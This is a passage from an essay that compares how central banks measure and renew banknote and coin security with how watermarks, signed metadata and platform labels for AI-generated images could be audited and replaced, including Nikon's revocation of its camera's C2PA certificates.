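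Even if most deceptive AI content is casual, it may cause only a minority of the harm. Suppose that 90 percent of it is casual, but that each well-planned fake does 20 times as much damage as a casual one. Casual fakes then cause only 31 percent of the harm (0.9/2.9). If marks and labels prevented half of that, total harm would fall by about 16 percent. This could easily justify a watermark that costs a company almost nothing per picture, but not a law that forces people to give up anonymity.

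Stricter marking rules would do little about the remaining harm, because a fraudster who already risks ten years in prison for cloning a voice has no reason to fear a labelling law. A higher chance of arrest might deter fraudsters more, but police would need enough investigators and quick access to records from AI companies, platforms and banks in other countries.

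## Measure how many fakes get through and renew the marks

Before paying for more investigators or better marks, a government would want to know how many fakes get through now. Central banks track the counterfeit rate, the number of counterfeits detected in a year per million genuine notes in circulation (parts per million, or ppm). If the rate rises, a design may need replacing.

### What the counterfeit rate leaves out

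The euro's counterfeit rate fell from 18 ppm in 2024 to 14 ppm in 2025, and the ECB's count of counterfeits fell 20 percent to 444,000. About 80 percent of them were €20 and €50 notes. The ECB says most counterfeits are easy to detect, which may be true, but its count includes only those that somebody detected.

A low rate can therefore mean either few fakes or poor checking. *Counterfeiting*, a working paper for the Bank of Canada (Chant, 2004), illustrates the problem with the roughly 129,000 counterfeits detected in circulation in Canada in 2001. About 350 would have been in circulation at any time if each had gone unnoticed for one day, and 645,000 if each had gone unnoticed for five years.

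How long fakes stay in circulation depends partly on how often the central bank processes notes. The Bank of Canada began processing notes less often after 1997, which gave fakes longer to accumulate even if counterfeiters produced them no faster.

The published rate also depends on the number of genuine notes, which includes notes that people keep in safes and rarely spend. If half of all genuine notes never change hands and all the fakes do, the rate among notes that people receive is about twice the published one. The difference could be large for the dollar, since the National Research Council estimates that two-thirds of US currency by value is held abroad, often as savings.

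The rate also leaves out counterfeits that police seize before anyone spends them. In the 2005 fiscal year, US authorities recorded $56.2 million in fakes passed and $14.7 million seized in the United States, compared with $4.8 million passed and $20.3 million seized abroad. A country whose police raid print shops early will have a low counterfeit rate even if its notes are easy to copy.

A low counterfeiting rate doesn't guarantee public confidence either. In Canada in 2001, people detected fewer than three fake $100 notes for every 10,000 genuine ones, yet in some areas as many as 15 percent of merchants refused to take $100 notes.

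### Estimating the fakes nobody noticed

Chant estimated how many counterfeits were circulating undetected by treating the public and the central bank as two successive filters. The method requires knowing how long a fake lasts before someone catches it, which is usually unknown, but Chant could estimate it from a criminal case. In mid-1998 police arrested the makers of a high-quality fake $100 note. The number of these fakes found each month peaked at about that time, then fell by roughly 8 percent a month. If people remove 8 percent of the remaining fakes each month, the average fake lasts 1/0.08 months, or slightly more than a year.

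In 2001 people and the central bank detected 46,649 fake $100 notes. If fakes lasted 1.04 years on average, about 48,500 were in circulation at any time (46,649 × 1.04). With 160 million genuine notes, that is 303 fakes per million genuine notes.

But the Bank of Canada found only 264 fakes per million in the $100 notes it processed. Chant attributes the difference to people who caught fakes the last time the notes changed hands before reaching the Bank. If the Bank finds *b* fakes per million and people catch a share *e* of fakes each time a note changes hands, the true rate is *b*/(1 − *e*). With *b* at 264 and a true rate of 303, *e* is about 13 percent. So people missed nearly nine in ten fake $100 notes at each transaction, but they still caught most of the fakes that were detected, because the notes changed hands so often.

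For the other denominations, Chant had no arrest to work from, so he inferred how long fakes lasted from how quickly genuine notes wore out. The total came to 84,047 fakes, or 84 per million notes, worth about $5.5 million.

Simpler methods give estimates from 75,000 to 529,000, although Chant considers the assumption behind the highest one implausible. Chant's own figure may be too high, because the gang's notes were unusually good and ordinary fakes probably don't last as long. It would be too low if the Bank's machines missed some of the fakes they processed.

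### Canada's counterfeiting wave

The detection rate in 2001 was about 129 counterfeits per million notes. In 2004 it was about 470 per million overall, 601 for the $20 note and 1,292 for the $10.

*The Canadian Journey*, the Bank of Canada's own history of the period by Moxley, Meubus and Brown, explains how this happened. The Bank had introduced a new series about every 15 years, because counterfeiters get better at copying a design the longer it stays in use. The higher denominations of its 1986 series eventually had a foil patch that changed from gold to green, which colour copiers couldn't reproduce. The patch protected those notes for most of the 1990s.

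The Bank had spent 16 years and millions of dollars developing the patch and was reluctant to pay for a successor. The federal government was cutting costs, counterfeiting was fairly low, and some commentators expected cash to disappear. The Bank decided to buy an existing product instead and chose an experimental material with a layer of plastic between two sheets of paper. In December 1999 the supplier withdrew its offer.

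The Bank went ahead with cotton paper. It issued the new $10 note in January 2001 and the $5 a year later. Both had three shiny maple leaves, an improvised substitute for an image that the plastic layer was supposed to carry. Counterfeiters had scanners and inkjet printers by then, and they soon copied the $10 in large numbers.

Meanwhile, a single operation in Windsor, Ontario, put about 70,000 convincing counterfeits of the older $100 note into circulation. News reports alarmed the public, and at the peak about 10 percent of Canadian retailers displayed signs refusing $100 notes.

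In early 2002 the Bank adopted a broader strategy. It would issue better notes, teach retailers and the public to check them, press police and prosecutors to take counterfeiting seriously, and remove older notes from circulation faster. The new $20, $50 and $100 notes appeared in 2004, with a holographic stripe, a paper watermark, a colour-shifting thread and a number that looked complete only when held up to the light. This time the Bank unveiled each design weeks or months in advance, so that shops and cash machine makers could prepare.

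| Year | Counterfeit rate (ppm) | Changes to the notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | About 129 | Weak new $10 |
| 2004 | About 470 | Stronger $20, $50 and $100 |
| 2005 | 326 | Stronger $10 |
| 2006 | 221 | Stronger $5 |
| 2010 | 35 | None (the year before the first polymer notes) |
| 2014 | 36 | None (polymer notes in use) |

In recent years the rate has been in single figures.

### Why the rate fell

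The Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006* credits the early part of the fall mainly to the new notes and to police who broke up counterfeiting operations. It also mentions stricter courts and better checking by retailers.

The case for the new notes is the strongest. By the end of 2006, about 87 percent of notes in active circulation (leaving out the $5) belonged to the new series, yet nearly three-quarters of counterfeits copied older notes. If both figures group the notes in the same way, the older series had about 20 times as many fakes per genuine note as the new one. The RCMP reported in 2007 that the features introduced in 2004 had eliminated hobbyist counterfeiters, although professionals had found ways to imitate the features.

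This comparison shows that counterfeiters preferred the weaker notes, but not how many would have given up if those notes had remained available. The strategy therefore included removing the old notes. Even this wasn't quite enough, since a spate of fakes in 2002 and 2003 copied a series that had long been out of circulation.

Police also made a difference, but more through individual cases than through the new national programme. The RCMP attributes roughly a fifth of the value of fakes passed or seized in 2004 to a single group in British Columbia, which police broke up that year. The dedicated teams in Montreal, Toronto and Vancouver were not set up until 2006, so they can't explain the drop to 326 ppm in 2005.

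Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of public education. The share of shops refusing $100 notes fell from 10 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, but that measures confidence rather than skill. Better training can raise the recorded counterfeit rate for a while, because cashiers notice fakes they would have accepted before.

The RCMP thinks a boom in credit and debit card fraud may have contributed to the decline in counterfeiting, and says criminals in Edmonton appeared to be switching to card fraud. If counterfeiters did switch crimes, part of the fall in the counterfeit rate was no gain to the public.

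The polymer notes didn't cause the main decline in counterfeiting, because the rate had already fallen by 93 percent before the Bank issued the first one in 2011. They may still have prevented another wave. In 2008, only four years after the Bank released the $100 note with the holographic stripe, counterfeiters produced convincing copies and passed over 63,700 of them, mostly in Toronto and Montreal.

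Between 2014 and 2024, the number of counterfeits passed in Canada fell by another 64 percent, according to the Bank of Canada. That alone would have cut the rate from 36 ppm to 13. But the value of genuine notes in circulation also grew by 79.5 percent. If their number grew equally fast, the rate would have dropped to about 7 ppm, and the last 6 ppm of that drop would have come from the growth in genuine notes, many of which may be stored rather than spent.

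### The round pound

Britain's Royal Mint measured counterfeiting more directly, by examining samples of £1 coins taken from circulation. Such a survey includes the fakes that everyone else missed, so it doesn't need an adjustment like Chant's. But it works only when fakes are common. A sample of 10,000 coins will contain about 300 fakes if 3 percent are counterfeit, while a sample of 10,000 euro notes would probably contain none.

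In late 2002 just under 1 percent of the sampled coins were fake, although a minister told Parliament that the sample might not represent all coins (Hansard, the official record, 2003). The next survey found almost the same rate. When asked again, the government replied that replacing the coin would not be good value for money and that the rate was "well within the level generally tolerated by monetary authorities" (Hansard, 2004). The rate was more than 100 times Chant's estimate for Canadian notes.

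CoinNews' *Counterfeit Pound Coins Double, How to Detect a Fake £1* (2008) reported that the share of fake £1 coins had doubled to 2 percent by 2008, or some 30 million coins. In 2014 HM Treasury, the finance ministry, put the share at about 3 percent and announced a replacement coin. By then the £1 coin had been in use for over thirty years, much longer than normal for a modern British coin.

People tolerated this because they had so little to lose by accepting a fake pound. The government had the figures all along but no limit at which it had to act, so it accepted a counterfeit rate of 1 percent and then 2 percent.

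Once it decided to act, replacing the coin took three years. A twelve-sided coin with better security features came out on 28 March 2017. According to the Royal Mint, about one in thirty of the old coins was fake by then. The old coin stopped being legal tender on 15 October, less than seven months later, though people can still pay it into a bank account.

### Designing the next note before the last one fails

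The National Research Council concluded in 2007 that the design cycle for US notes had to speed up because home equipment was improving quickly, but it didn't propose an interval. It estimated that the simplest new features would take three or four years to reach a banknote, others up to seven, and the most radical ones longer still. A central bank that starts work when counterfeits appear will therefore be years late, as Canada was.

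The council proposed keeping a range of features in development and dropping the ones that fail. It also noted that the United States had no scientific programme for field-testing features, although companies routinely field-test new products.

Frequent redesign is expensive, mostly for the businesses that handle cash. The Bank of Canada spent close to $20 million developing its first polymer series, while banks, shops and the vending and gaming industries spent an estimated $100 million adapting their machines. The new notes cost 23 cents each instead of 10, but they last about four times as long, so they cost less over their lifetime.

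### What to count when nobody knows the total

AI content has no counterfeit rate, because nobody knows how many synthetic items exist or how many of them deceive anyone. Chant's method doesn't help, because it relies on the central bank as a last checkpoint that catches practically every fake it sees, and no one can catch fake pictures that reliably. A survey like the Royal Mint's wouldn't work either, because an expert can tell whether a coin is counterfeit but often can't tell whether a photograph is.

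A researcher could take 10,000 random pictures from a platform and count how many carry a watermark. If 300 did, at least about 3 percent of the platform's pictures would be AI-generated or AI-edited, assuming few false positives. But a rise to 5 percent the next year might only mean that another company had started marking its output.

A more useful approach is to post files of known origin and see what happens to them. This measures how well the marking system works, rather than how many fakes there are. Suppose an auditor makes 400 images with AI tools that add both a watermark and signed metadata, posts them on a platform from ordinary accounts, and then looks at them as a viewer would.

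| Check | Images that pass | Share | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark still readable in the downloaded copy | 380 | 95% | ±2.1 |
| Signed metadata still in that copy | 40 | 10% | ±2.9 |
| Platform shows an AI label | 268 | 67% | ±4.6 |

For a share *p* in a sample of *n* images, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the labels, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33/400), or 4.6 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 62 and 72 percent. Indicator's result for Instagram, 15 labels on 105 images, has a margin of about 7 points.

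The separate checks show where the system fails. At least 112 images still had a readable watermark but no label, so the platform could fix most of the problem by reading those watermarks.

Halving the margin takes four times as many images. Comparing two audits also takes more images, because each has its own margin of error. With 400 images each time, a rise from 67 to 72 percent could easily be chance, since the margin on the difference is 6.5 points. With 1,600 images each time, the margin would be about 3.3 points, and the auditor could be fairly confident that the platform had improved.

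The formula assumes that each image is an independent test, which is often wrong. A platform may recognise everything from two AI companies and nothing from a third, as Indicator found to be roughly the case on LinkedIn and Pinterest. An auditor who tests equal numbers of images from each company will then find that the platform labels 67 percent of them, however many images are tested. If the third company's tool made only 10 percent of the AI images that people post, the platform would be labelling 90 percent of those images, and if it made 60 percent, the platform would be labelling only 40 percent. An auditor should therefore report the results for each tool separately and include as many tools as possible.

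The auditor should also post real photographs without marks. If none of 400 gets an AI label, the rate of false labels is probably below 0.75 percent, which still allows up to 7,500 false labels per million real photographs. The auditor could also run a batch of marked AI images through a popular removal tool before posting them, to test how well the system works against petty criminals as well as opportunists. The audit would still miss fakes from models that don't mark their output.

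A regulator who repeats the test can set a target for the result. The Bank of Canada said in its 2006 report that it wanted fewer than 100 counterfeits per million notes by 2009. The EU code sets no such target for marks. A rule that the scheme must be replaced or repaired when the test catches less than a minimum share of planted files would help prevent the kind of drift that Britain allowed with the pound.

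### New watermarks and old pictures

When a watermark no longer works well enough, a company can release a new one much faster than a central bank can print new notes. But Google's decoder, for example, must keep recognising every mark already released, and Google can't make those marks more varied or harder to copy. *SynthID-Image* predicts that several versions of the watermark will eventually be in use, which will take more computing power and make it harder to decide whether a picture is marked.

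False positives add up across versions, as they do across different kinds of mark. If a decoder checks for five versions and each has an independent false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the combined rate is about 0.5 percent. To keep the combined rate at 0.1 percent, Google would have to hold each version to about 0.02 percent, and would then miss more marks.

Renewing the marks also works better against removal than against forgery. Someone who wants an unmarked picture from the latest Google model has to defeat the latest watermark, and an old removal tool may not work on it. But a forger can fake whichever version is easiest among those the detector still accepts, just as Canadian counterfeiters kept copying the older notes.

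If forgers learned to copy an old mark, Google could stop accepting it, but then it could no longer recognise the genuine pictures that carry it. Google could instead accept the old mark only with evidence, such as an entry in its own log, that the picture existed before the forgeries began.

### Revoking Nikon's certificates

A signature is easier to cancel than a watermark, because it depends on a certificate that the issuer can revoke. Nikon had to revoke certificates within weeks of introducing signed photographs on its Z6 III camera.

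Nikon released the feature on 27 August 2025. In early September a photographer, Adam Horshack, found that the camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, would sign a picture taken by another camera that had no signing feature. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack then made an AI image of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw file format, and got the camera to sign that too. The camera signed an exact digital copy of the image, not a photograph of a screen. An online C2PA checker accepted the signature.

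Horshack used an ordinary feature of the camera to give the signing system the wrong picture to sign. The system worked correctly, and Horshack didn't need to steal a key or break any encryption.

Nikon first suspended the service. That stopped it from issuing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign fakes. Nikon then told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces the message, which warns that the credentials on pictures already taken "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

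Nikon had little choice, since nobody could tell from a signature whether the picture had come through the lens. But honest photographers also lost their proof. Britons can still take an old pound coin to a bank, whereas a photographer with a genuine Nikon picture had nowhere to exchange its credential for a valid one.

A trusted timestamp can limit the damage in other cases. If a thief steals a key in June, a checker can keep accepting signatures that provably date from May. Timestamps wouldn't have helped Nikon's customers, because the flaw was there from the first day. Revocation also works only if the checking software looks for it. An old program, or one without an internet connection, may still show a cancelled signature as valid.

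### Files that nobody can recall

Central banks differ in how they retire old designs. The United States has never recalled or demonetised its notes, so a forger can still choose to copy an old one. Canada worked with its banks to withdraw old notes as they passed through, and Britain set a deadline for spending the old pound. All of these policies rely on money eventually returning to a bank.

Unlike banknotes, marked files don't return to their issuer. Copies of a picture may sit on thousands of phones and websites, and the company that marked it can't find most of them. The company can change only which marks checkers accept, so withdrawing an old mark is more like setting a deadline for old notes, as Britain did, than collecting them, as Canada did.

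A deadline is fairer if people can exchange what they hold. A newspaper that still has its originals could sign its archive again when a certificate or signing method becomes unsafe. Photographers could deposit originals with a trusted archive while their signatures are still valid, and the archive could add its own. The new signature would prove only that the archive held the file on the date of signing and had found the old signature valid, but after a failure like Nikon's that might be the best evidence left.

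The European Commission says that its AI Office will review the EU's code of practice, which dates from June 2026, at least every two years and may propose a streamlined process for updates. Two years is much shorter than the 15 years between Canada's banknote series. But Horshack defeated Nikon's system in about a week, and the first tools that claimed to remove Claude's watermark appeared within days of its announcement. Companies will have to replace broken marks between reviews, and they can do so only if they have a successor ready.
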